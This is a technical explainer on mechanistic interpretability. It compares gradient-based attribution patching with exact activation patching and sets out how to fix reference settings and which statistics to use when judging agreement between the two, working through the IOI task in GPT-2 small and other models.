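# Checking attribution methods against activation patching, and what a good match says about a circuit

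## Activation patching, its cheap estimates and the circuits built from them

Activation patching measures which parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. A researcher replaces the value of one part with the value it has on a different input, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the output changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call this the gold standard for locating behaviour inside a language model. Testing every part takes a lot of computation because each one needs a separate run. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all parts at once from gradients, the slopes that training algorithms compute. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal computations. Researchers in that field often use the results to assemble a circuit, a small part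 of the network that they think is responsible for the behaviour.

Attribution scores may not match the activation patching effects they estimate. Even if every score is accurate, the circuit built from them may describe the network incorrectly.

### The prompt pair and the output metric

The usual example is indirect object identification (IOI). A language model reads "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and has to predict the next word, which should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, does this.

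GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones, and an MLP, a block of neurons that works on each token position separately. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each position that runs through all the layers. It starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each head and MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary.

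A component is any part of the model whose value a researcher can record and overwrite. Its value on a particular prompt is its activation. A component can be an attention head, an MLP output, a single neuron or the residual stream at one position. It can also be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses activations as a sum of a few directions.

Patching needs two prompts that match except in one detail. The sentence above is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", giving "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". The output metric, M, is a single number computed from the model's output. Here it is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on both prompts. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 clean IOI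 sentences. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, although the right name's average probability was only 49%.

In *Attribution Patching*, the post that proposed the method of that name, Nanda argues for working with pairs of prompts. A model runs many computations at once on any text, such as detecting that the text is English, that a name is due next, and that "John" is a more common word than "Mary". Both prompts trigger nearly all of these in the same way, so swapping activations between the runs leaves them unchanged and affects only what depends on who gave the drink. The logit difference also helps, because anything that raises both names equally cancels out. The drawback is that patching on this pair cannot show how the model detects that a name is due. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) puts this strongly, saying that the corrupted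 prompt essentially defines the task.

### Activation patching, step by step

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activation of every component.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record M.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the activation of component i with the stored one when the computation gets there. All later layers recompute from the altered value.
4. Record M again and subtract.

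The result is the measured effect of component i:

measured effect of i = M(clean run with component i replaced) − M(clean run)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 2.0 after swapping one head's activation. The measured effect of that head is −1.5, so its clean activation was supporting the right answer. Effects can also be positive. Wang and colleagues used a variant of the procedure that patches only the direct path from a head to the output. They found a few late heads whose replacement lowered the logit difference sharply, and two whose replacement raised it because their original outputs had been reducing the model's preference for the correct name.

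Other papers call the technique causal tracing, causal mediation analysis or interchange intervention, sometimes with small differences in meaning. Nanda runs the swap the other way, putting clean activations into the corrupted run. Both the direction of the swap and the choice of corrupted prompt change what an effect means. Every version measures effects by actually intervening on the model, so it can serve as the reference for scores that take less compute.

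### The estimate from gradients

Attribution patching (AtP) replaces the rerun with a straight-line guess. Hold everything else in the clean run fixed and treat M as a function of component i's activation alone. Write a for the clean activation, a′ for the corrupted one, and δ for the difference a′ − a. Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

The gradient ∇M(a) holds one slope for each number in the activation, the rate at which M changes as that number changes. H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change. Moving M(a) to the left-hand side leaves the measured effect there. Keeping only the first term on the right leaves the estimate:

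estimate for i = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If the activation is a single number that falls from 1.0 to 0.4, and the slope is 2, the estimate is −1.2. The estimate is exact if M follows a straight line between the two activations. Otherwise, its error consists of the terms it leaves out, and Zhang and Wang find that the quadratic term, ½ δᵀHδ, usually dominates.

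Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use this form, with the slope taken on the clean run. Nanda takes it on the corrupted run because his patches start there. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea of the expansion, which is older than the name, to work by Figurnov in 2016 and Molchanov in 2017. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended it from components to edges, the connections that feed one component's output into another.

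Linear estimates are convenient because they add up within a layer. The estimate for an attention layer equals the sum of the estimates for its heads, whereas the measured effects of patching each head may not sum to the measured effect of patching the whole layer.

### What each method costs

Activation patching takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for each component, plus two to supply the baseline and the stored activations. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. The backward pass computes gradients by working back from M through every intermediate value in the network, so a single pass gives the slope for every component, and the estimates then require only subtraction and multiplication.

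GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough to patch one by one without an estimate. But *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the same model. For Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token position as separate. A careful study averages over many prompt pairs, which further multiplies the number of patching runs.

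Nanda works out the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of four forward passes and is about 30,000 times faster. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head across all positions, then split up by position only the heads that mattered.

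### What Nanda claimed

Nanda wrote the method up from an unfinished project he had worked on at Anthropic, and he was modest about it. He recommended attribution patching for exploration, as a fast way to narrow down hypotheses before testing them more rigorously. One simple recipe was to check the highest-scoring components with real activation patching. He cared much more about false negatives than false positives, because a false positive wastes only one check, while an important component with a score near zero would never be checked.

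His evidence was one notebook on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. There, the estimates tracked the measured effects well for head outputs and most layer outputs, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. They recovered the general structure of the known IOI circuit. He did not claim that the method was perfectly reliable, strictly better than activation patching, or able to confirm a hypothesis by itself.

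Kramár and colleagues later ran the first systematic comparison and found two kinds of false negative, in which the swap has a substantial effect but the estimate is far too small. This weakens his suggestion that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails too. The same study supports his main recommendation, which is to use attribution patching to decide which components to check first. For that purpose, the plain version beat the rival fast methods they tried, and only their own corrected version did better.

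### From scores to a circuit

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their IOI circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes, and accounts for 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Three of the classes perform the main steps of the computation. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer later attention away from "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers found the heads by hand, tracing influence back from the logits and studying what each head attended to.

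Automatic methods skip most of that work. Syed and colleagues score every edge, sort the scores by absolute value and keep the top k edges. Hanna and colleagues instead add edges by greedy search, then prune every node that has no incoming or no outgoing edges left. Both procedures produce a list of edges without explaining what any of them does. A full circuit claim must also explain those roles, which takes further work.

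### Three meanings of "faithful"

Interpretability papers use the word "faithful" for scores, for circuits and for explanations, and the evidence needed differs in each case.

For scores, it means that an estimate matches a measured effect. Syed and colleagues use it this way when they plot attribution scores against activation patching scores. The match was poor in a small model that completes Python documentation strings, with an R² of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines this sense formally, requiring that the scores predict the observed effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and that training has prepared the model for the altered states. "Agreement" is a clearer word for this match, and good agreement in one model does not establish it in others. In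 *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, estimates and measured effects correlated at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. But in π0.5, the type of perturbation that attribution patching predicted would have the largest positive effect had a negative measured effect.

Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task after they ablate all edges outside it, overwriting them with corrupted activations. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on their 26 heads, using average activations instead, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Circuit faithfulness concerns only output, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the model on one input while computing a vastly different function. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), the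 faithfulness score was sometimes higher for the worse of two circuits, even when both had the same size and came from the same discovery method.

The oldest and most demanding sense of faithfulness applies to explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg separate this from plausibility, or how convincing the interpretation looks to a person, and they expect faithfulness to come in degrees because any interpretation simplifies. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several proxies that are not equivalent. One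 measures how much the prediction drops when the top-scoring inputs are deleted. Another only checks that the scores add up to the change in output, a test that some methods pass by construction.

### Method validity and circuit validity

A scoring method has method validity if it estimates what it claims to estimate, here the measured effects of single components. The evidence for this is high agreement between its scores and those effects. A circuit has circuit validity if the circuit, with the roles given to its parts, correctly explains how the model produces the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg call this faithfulness, but the separate measure known as circuit faithfulness is only partial evidence for it.

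Method validity concerns the effect of changing one component at a time while the rest of the clean run stays in place. Building a circuit involves removing most of the network at once and assigning roles to the components that remain. So even if the scores matched every measured effect exactly, a circuit built from them could still be missing components, or the roles assigned to its components could be wrong.

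Hanna and colleagues came close to running this experiment when they built circuits directly from activation patching scores, which have no approximation error. They still call those circuits imperfect because the procedure scores each edge independently. Zhang and Wang show that patching components i and j together adds an interaction term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which no score for a single component contains. The number of extra gradient computations needed to compute these terms for all pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

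Redundancy is the simplest case. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing. Both have a measured effect of zero, a perfect estimator scores both at zero, and the circuit omits both. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Nanda suspects that a linear estimate may even have an advantage over patching with such backup heads, since it can flag a head as important when the rest of the model compensates for patching it and the measured effect is almost zero.

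Exact patching scores don't establish what role each component plays either. Nanda's patching results show information about the second name moving to the end of the sentence around layers 7 and 8. He notes that these results fit equally well whether the model detects the repeated name before or after the move.

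## Setting up the activation patching reference

Researchers who test attribution scores often treat activation patching results as ground truth. Each result is exact, but it measures only how much one metric changes when one component is set to one value in one run. A different corrupted prompt or metric can make the result smaller or larger, or change its sign, so researchers should fix these choices before they compare any estimate with the reference. If they try several references and keep the one that agrees best, they will overstate the estimator's accuracy.

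### The replacement value

There are two common ways to corrupt a prompt. A token swap replaces a key word with a similar one, as in the IOI pair above. Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. Noise doesn't require a matching prompt, so it is easy to apply to any text.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether corrupting prompts with noise and with token swaps leads to the same conclusions. In every experiment, they copied clean activations into corrupted runs, and the noise was three times as large as the standard deviation of the token embeddings. One experiment ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject (here the landmark),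 five adjacent layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost vanished with token swaps. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swaps instead gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four, so no fixed correction converts one kind of result into the other.

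On the IOI task, they corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts and patched each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Even with the same metric, they detected different heads when they corrupted the prompts with noise than when they swapped tokens. With noise, a duplicate token head in the first layer also got a negative score, although according to Wang and colleagues it helps with the task. On a task where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, the heads detected with noise overlapped very little with those detected with swaps.

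Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never arose in training. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give the correct name 58% of their attention on average. After a token swap, they attend to the other name in the same pattern, since the swapped prompt is also an ordinary IOI sentence. After noise, they give one name 26% of their attention and the other 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the full logit difference in the swapped run, but only about half of it in the noised run. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it still seems enough to make token swaps the default, with noise as a fallback when no replacement word has the right number of tokens.

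The choice of which word to corrupt also matters. Corrupting the second "John", as in the running example, missed at least two of the three name mover heads under every combination of corruption method and metric they tried. When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, five of the six combinations found all three, and none of the six found an S-inhibition head. Corrupting different words traces different information through the model. An estimator that gives name movers low scores when the second "John" is corrupted may be right, because their exact effects are also small there.

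Ablation needs no matched prompt, because it overwrites the activation with a constant or with a value from an unrelated prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning inside a network, so the component's average over a dataset is a slightly more principled constant. Either constant removes everything else the component was carrying, so ablation can flag a component that only helps the model recognise English. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, presents zero ablation as the option for cases without a contrasting prompt and warns that it takes the model off distribution by construction.

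Ablation and patching can also disagree. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that the two depend on different quantities, neither of which bounds the other. In one constructed case, patching any single component flips the decision, but ablating any single component by editing weights does not.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons why an ablated model gets worse. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts a value that misleads them, for example by making the input look like a different one. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

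a* = argminₐ E[ L( f(x with the component set to a), f(x) ) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output on prompt x, L measures how far one output is from another, and E is the average over the task's prompts. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's importance under optimal ablation was 11% of its importance under zero ablation and 33% of its importance under mean ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing. Of the three methods, optimal ablation also gave the component ranking closest to the one from prompts with swapped names, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

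Optimal ablation is therefore the strongest option for tasks with no good prompt pair. However, it requires an optimisation for each component and, like any ablation, measures the importance of all the information the component carries.

### Noising or denoising

The step-by-step procedure above uses noising, which shows which components the behaviour needs. Denoising, which Nanda uses, shows which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the results differ. If component C produces the answer only when A and B both have their clean values, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. In the redundant case described earlier, where either A or B is enough, noising only one has no effect, but denoising A alone restores the answer.

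Whether denoising finds a component also depends on the component's depth in the circuit. In a hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the results of every earlier step.

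Noising is better for finding all the steps in a chain, and denoising is better for finding components that can stand in for one another. Backup heads reduce the measured effect of noising a head, but they don't always hide it completely. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Zhang and Nanda ran all their comparisons by denoising, so their figures may not carry over to noising.

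### The output metric

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so a head that adds 1 to the logit difference does so more or less regardless of the other components. By contrast, raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A nearly linear metric also suits attribution methods that use a linear approximation.

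Probability can't fall below zero, so using it as the metric can hide components that work against the right answer. With the second "John" swapped, GPT-2 small gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so patching a head could lower that average by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a harmful head as detected only if it scored below −0.027. Head 10 in layer 11, one of the two that push against the correct name, scored −0.022, so probability missed it, though logit difference detected it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005 and this metric missed both heads. On the factual prompts, the choice of metric also changed which words seemed to matter. With token swaps, the summed effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in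 logit difference.

Log-probability is less distorted than probability, but it stops rising once the correct answer is the model's top prediction. It also cannot distinguish a head that raises "Mary" above other names from one that raises every name.

The logit difference can also mislead. On a symmetric IOI pair, it might be 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model and makes every token equally likely brings the difference to zero, which looks like half the behaviour restored. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately to catch this.

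Some metrics work for activation patching but not for gradient methods. Accuracy changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the clean one, is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero. Plain attribution patching in the noising direction would therefore score every component at zero.

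### Component size and token position

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large components, such as the residual stream, which need few runs, and then splitting up the ones that matter.

Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone. On the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, using Gaussian noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peaks from summing the single-layer effects. The layers may complete a step together that none completes alone, or a wide patch may block corrupted information from passing through the window. Either way, an estimate for a whole window needs a reference that patches the whole window in one run.

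Token positions raise the same issue. A researcher can patch a head at every position in one run or at each position separately. For a joint patch, the matching linear estimate is the sum of the signed estimates at each position. If the head helps at one position and hurts equally at another, an estimate near zero may be correct for the joint patch, but it would hide both effects from someone who wants to know where the head acts.

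Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much pooling changes a ranking. They scored the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with edge attribution patching (EAP), the edge version of AtP. They then ranked the edges once by summing signed scores across positions, which lets opposite signs cancel, and once by summing absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, while lists made with the same method on different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%. Summing absolute values also has a drawback, because an edge with small scores at many positions can outrank an edge with one large score. Ranking by the largest score at any position instead changed 17.5% of the top 1%. These scores are estimates, so rankings based on exact effects might change by a different amount.

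Treating each token position separately requires prompts whose positions correspond. When prompts differ in length, Haklay and colleagues label spans by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

### Matching the estimate to the reference

Attribution patching approximates one particular function between two particular points, so the estimate has to use the same prompt pair, direction, metric and endpoint (the value that the activation moves to) as the patch. The formula given earlier, (a′ − a) · ∇M(a), is the noising estimate. For denoising, the two activations change places and the gradient comes from the corrupted run:

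denoising estimate = (a − a′) · ∇M(a′)

A small example shows what happens if noising and denoising are mixed up. Let M = A × B, with both components equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising A lowers M from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. The slope of M with respect to A in the clean run is B = 1, so the noising estimate is also −1. Denoising A leaves M at 0, because B is still 0. The slope in the corrupted run is 0, so the denoising estimate is also 0. Each estimate is exact for its own direction, but comparing the noising estimate with the denoising effect would wrongly suggest a large error.

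Using different replacement activations in the reference and the estimate causes a similar problem. If the reference patches in a dataset mean, the estimate must use the difference between that mean and the clean activation.

### One prompt or a whole task

With these settings fixed, a component's effect on one prompt pair is an exact number. Claims about circuits usually concern its average effect over a task:

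average effect of i = E[ measured effect of i on a prompt pair drawn from the task ]

Nobody can run every possible IOI sentence, so researchers can only estimate this average from a sample, even if they compute each effect in the sample exactly. They also have to choose how to average. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) averages within each dataset and then across datasets, which gives a small dataset as much weight as a large one.

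Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much exact effects vary between prompts. They patched every edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt of an IOI dataset, in the noising direction, and computed each edge's coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of its effects divided by their mean. The CV was often close to 0.5 for the exact effects and often above 1 for EAP estimates of them. They conclude that the effects themselves differ between prompts and that the approximation adds noise.

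The variation in exact effects is well established for this model and task, but the measurement took too much compute to repeat on others. Averaging over prompts reduces the problem. At a CV of 0.5, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of its value. That is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one, but not to rank two edges with almost equal effects.

A CV can rise because the mean shrinks or because the spread grows, so the claim about approximation noise needs more care. A CV can also miss errors completely, since an estimator that halved every effect would have the same CV as the exact effects but be wrong on every prompt. Measuring approximation error requires comparing each estimate with the exact effect on the same prompt.

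To see how the variation affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues also resampled each dataset 100 times and rebuilt the circuit each time from edge scores based on integrated gradients. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. On IOI, it was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, but only 0.39 and 0.34 in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model.

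Circuits from freshly generated datasets overlapped more, at 0.79 on average, but the comparison may be confounded. On IOI, the circuits for the base Llama model gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts with resampled data and on 15% with fresh data. The error rates varied little within either group, so resampling noise alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

The selected edges also changed when Méloux and colleagues varied the amplitude of the corrupting Gaussian noise from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic near 0.2. A reference built on Gaussian noise therefore needs a fixed amplitude.

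The simplest precaution when comparing attribution estimates with measured patching effects is to compute both on the same prompts and store the values for each prompt. The two averages then share most of their sampling error, and bootstrap intervals can show how much uncertainty remains.

### Settings to report

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report how much their results vary under resampling, to justify their settings and to vary the corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics for every patch, since each costs little once the model has run. Reports should also say whether the sample includes prompts that the model gets wrong, which Zhang and Nanda dropped in their arithmetic experiments. For the running example, a full statement could look like this:

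| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and prompts | GPT-2 small; 200 generated IOI sentences, including those the model gets wrong |
| Replacement value | Activation from the paired prompt, with the second "John" changed to "Mary" |
| Direction | Noising |
| Output metric | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John"; effect = patched run minus clean run, without normalisation |
| Component | Output of one attention head |
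| Token positions | All positions in a single patch |
| Averaging | Signed mean over prompts, with the standard deviation |
| Estimate | Clean-run gradient on the same prompt pairs, with signed scores added across positions |

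## Computing agreement between estimates and measured effects

Once the reference settings are fixed, a comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose the components and the prompt pairs.
2. Patch each component on each pair and store the measured effect.
3. Compute the estimate for the same component on the same pair.
4. Plot the estimates on the horizontal axis and the measured effects on the vertical axis, and draw the line on which the two are equal.
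5. Calculate the statistics that suit the intended use of the scores.

The plot comes first because an even scatter around the line and a shapeless cloud with one distant point can have the same correlation. Effects often differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so a second plot of absolute values on logarithmic axes helps.

### Choosing components and prompts

A researcher can patch every attention head when there are only a few hundred, but usually has to sample the neurons. Zhang and Wang sampled 256 neurons from each layer.

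The sample should include more than the highest-scoring components, because it would otherwise leave out the false negatives. Errors among the highest-scoring components also don't reliably predict errors elsewhere. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the neurons with the largest estimates and shifted all the other estimates by the median error. This increased the overall error in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

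A random sample represents the typical error well but misses rare, important components. One layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. If ten of them matter, a random sample of 256 will usually contain none. Zhang and colleagues sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, split the list into eight equal groups and draw the same number from each. A researcher can also draw more heavily from the top group, but must then weight each neuron in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Sampling cannot fully replace patching every component on a few prompts when the aim is to find which of the largest effects an estimator missed.

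### Six statistics

Write xᵢ for the estimate for component i, yᵢ for its measured effect, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages over components.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the R² mentioned earlier. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so an estimator that halves every effect still scores 1. Pearson suits comparisons of relative size when no component's effect is much larger than the rest.

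The regression slope is the slope of the best-fitting line for predicting measured effects from estimates:

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Linear regression of measured effects on estimates is suited to calibration, which means converting an estimate into the expected measured effect. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, no conversion is needed.

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau also uses only the order. Take every possible pair of components and count the pairs that both lists put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

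τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is easier to interpret than Spearman's correlation because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the estimates put in the right order. Both measures suit uses that depend on the whole ranking.

Relative absolute error adds up the errors and divides by the total size of the measured effects:

relative absolute error = Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ|yᵢ|

An estimator that gives every component a score of zero has an error of 100%. This statistic is useful to researchers who report the scores as effect sizes or add them up. For plain attribution patching on Gemma-2-9B neurons, Zhang and colleagues found errors between 1.4% and 1.8% on three tasks.

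Top-k recall is the fraction of the k components with the largest measured effects that are also among the k with the largest estimates, usually ranked by absolute value. It is suitable when the estimates are used to shortlist components or to build a circuit from the k highest-scoring ones. The result depends on k, so reports should give recall for several values of k.

### How one component can produce a high correlation

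In this invented example, the estimator gets component A nearly right and puts the other five in exactly the reverse order:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Estimate | 9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The statistics disagree sharply:

| Statistic | Value | Use it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.988 | Comparing relative sizes when no component dominates |
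| Regression slope | 1.10 | Converting estimates into expected effects |
| Spearman correlation | −0.14 | Using the whole ranking |
| Kendall's tau | −0.33 | Using the whole ranking, pair by pair |
| Relative absolute error | 26% | Reporting effect sizes or adding them up |
| Top-3 recall | 1 in 3 | Choosing components to check or keep |

The high Pearson value and the slope near 1 both come from component A. It contributes 54.8 of the 65.4 in the Pearson numerator, and without it the correlation would be −1.

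For the Spearman correlation, the squared rank differences are 0, 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which sum to 40. With six components and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 40/(6 × 35), or −0.14. The absolute errors sum to 3.4 and the measured effects to 13, which gives the relative error of 26%. The three largest measured effects belong to A, B and C, but the three largest estimates belong to A, F and E.

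These scores are good enough to find the most important component, but a three-component circuit built from them would include two wrong components. The relative error barely reflects these mistakes because the five small components account for only 3 of the 13 units of effect. Replacing their estimates with zeros would raise the error only from 26% to 31%.

A report that gives a relative error should also state the denominator. Zhang and Wang use a top-5 relative error, which is the mean absolute error over the five components with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of measured effects. For the six components above, this error is 5%.

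In real data too, lower error can come with worse recall. In one test of a method for choosing which heads to check exactly, Zhang and colleagues reduced the mean absolute error by 11%, but recall of the ten largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

### The 2023 scatter plot of edges

Syed and colleagues plotted estimates and measured effects for the edges of the small docstring model described earlier. Besides the R² of 0.27, they report a best-fitting line with a slope of 0.531. They conclude that attribution patching makes an edge look about twice as important as it is. This conclusion follows only if estimates are on the horizontal axis and measured effects are on the vertical axis, so that an estimate of 1.0 predicts a measured effect of about 0.53.

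The slope is weaker evidence of overestimation than it seems. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, its slope and the slope for predicting estimates from measured effects multiply to R². Swapping the axes would therefore give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that attribution patching *under*estimates effects by half. Both slopes are shallow because the correlation is weak. Dividing 0.531 by the correlation of 0.52 shows that the standard deviation of the measured effects was about 1.02 times that of the estimates, so the two were about equally spread out.

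The individual outliers are better evidence. For the edge with the largest estimate, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and confirmed that the estimate was too high. The other outliers they show were also overestimates, all for edges that start at the model's embeddings.

The R² may also be too low for a reason unrelated to the approximation. Syed and colleagues define the measured effect as an absolute value but the attribution score as a signed number, and they cite these two definitions for the plot. If they plotted those quantities, an edge whose effect and estimate are both −2 would appear as a large error, because its measured effect would be plotted as 2.

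Despite the weak correlation, edge attribution patching recovered hand-built circuits better than the other methods they tested, averaged over three tasks.

### Kendall's tau in four newer comparisons

Zhang and Wang ranked all the attention heads in four models by their average absolute score over prompts, once using estimates and once using measured effects. Their output metric was the log-probability of the correct token. The table gives their results for plain attribution patching. "Year" is the end-year task described earlier.

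| Model and task | Heads | Kendall's tau | NDCG@5 | Top-5 relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 384 | 0.350 | 1.00 | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 1,024 | 0.409 | 0.72 | 19.8% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 144 | 0.568 | 1.00 | 18.1% |
| Pythia-410M, year | 384 | 0.582 | 1.00 | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 208 | 0.650 | 0.87 | 16.5% |
| GPT-2 small, year | 144 | 0.687 | 1.00 | 44.1% |
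| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 208 | 0.719 | 1.00 | 51.7% |

NDCG@5 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is a score from search-engine research that gives more credit for correct items near the top of a list. The published values fit a version that counts a head as correct if it belongs to the true top five. A score of 1.00 then means that the five heads with the highest estimates are the true top five, and 0.87 means that only the fifth is wrong.

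At a tau of 0.35, the estimates put about two pairs in three in the right order. At 0.72, they get 86% right. Zhang and Wang report p-values below one in a million for every row, but these only show that some relationship exists.

Pythia-410M on IOI has the lowest tau in the table, yet its estimates identified all five top heads. This can happen because tau weights every pair of heads equally. The model's 384 heads form 73,536 pairs, and in 90% of them both heads are outside the top 20. Tau therefore mostly measures how well the estimates order heads that have little effect.

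A good ranking can also come with poor estimates of effect size. The two highest tau values in the table appear alongside the two largest errors. Part of the reason may be that tau compares averages over prompts. For Gemma-2-2B on facts, the averaged estimates found all five top heads, but Zhang and Wang also report that the estimated and measured top-five lists overlapped by 47.3%. Two lists of five can only overlap by a multiple of 20%, so this figure must be an average over single prompts. On average, the estimates found fewer than half of the five most important heads for a given prompt. The per-prompt figure is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to explain a single output.

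### Components with effects near zero

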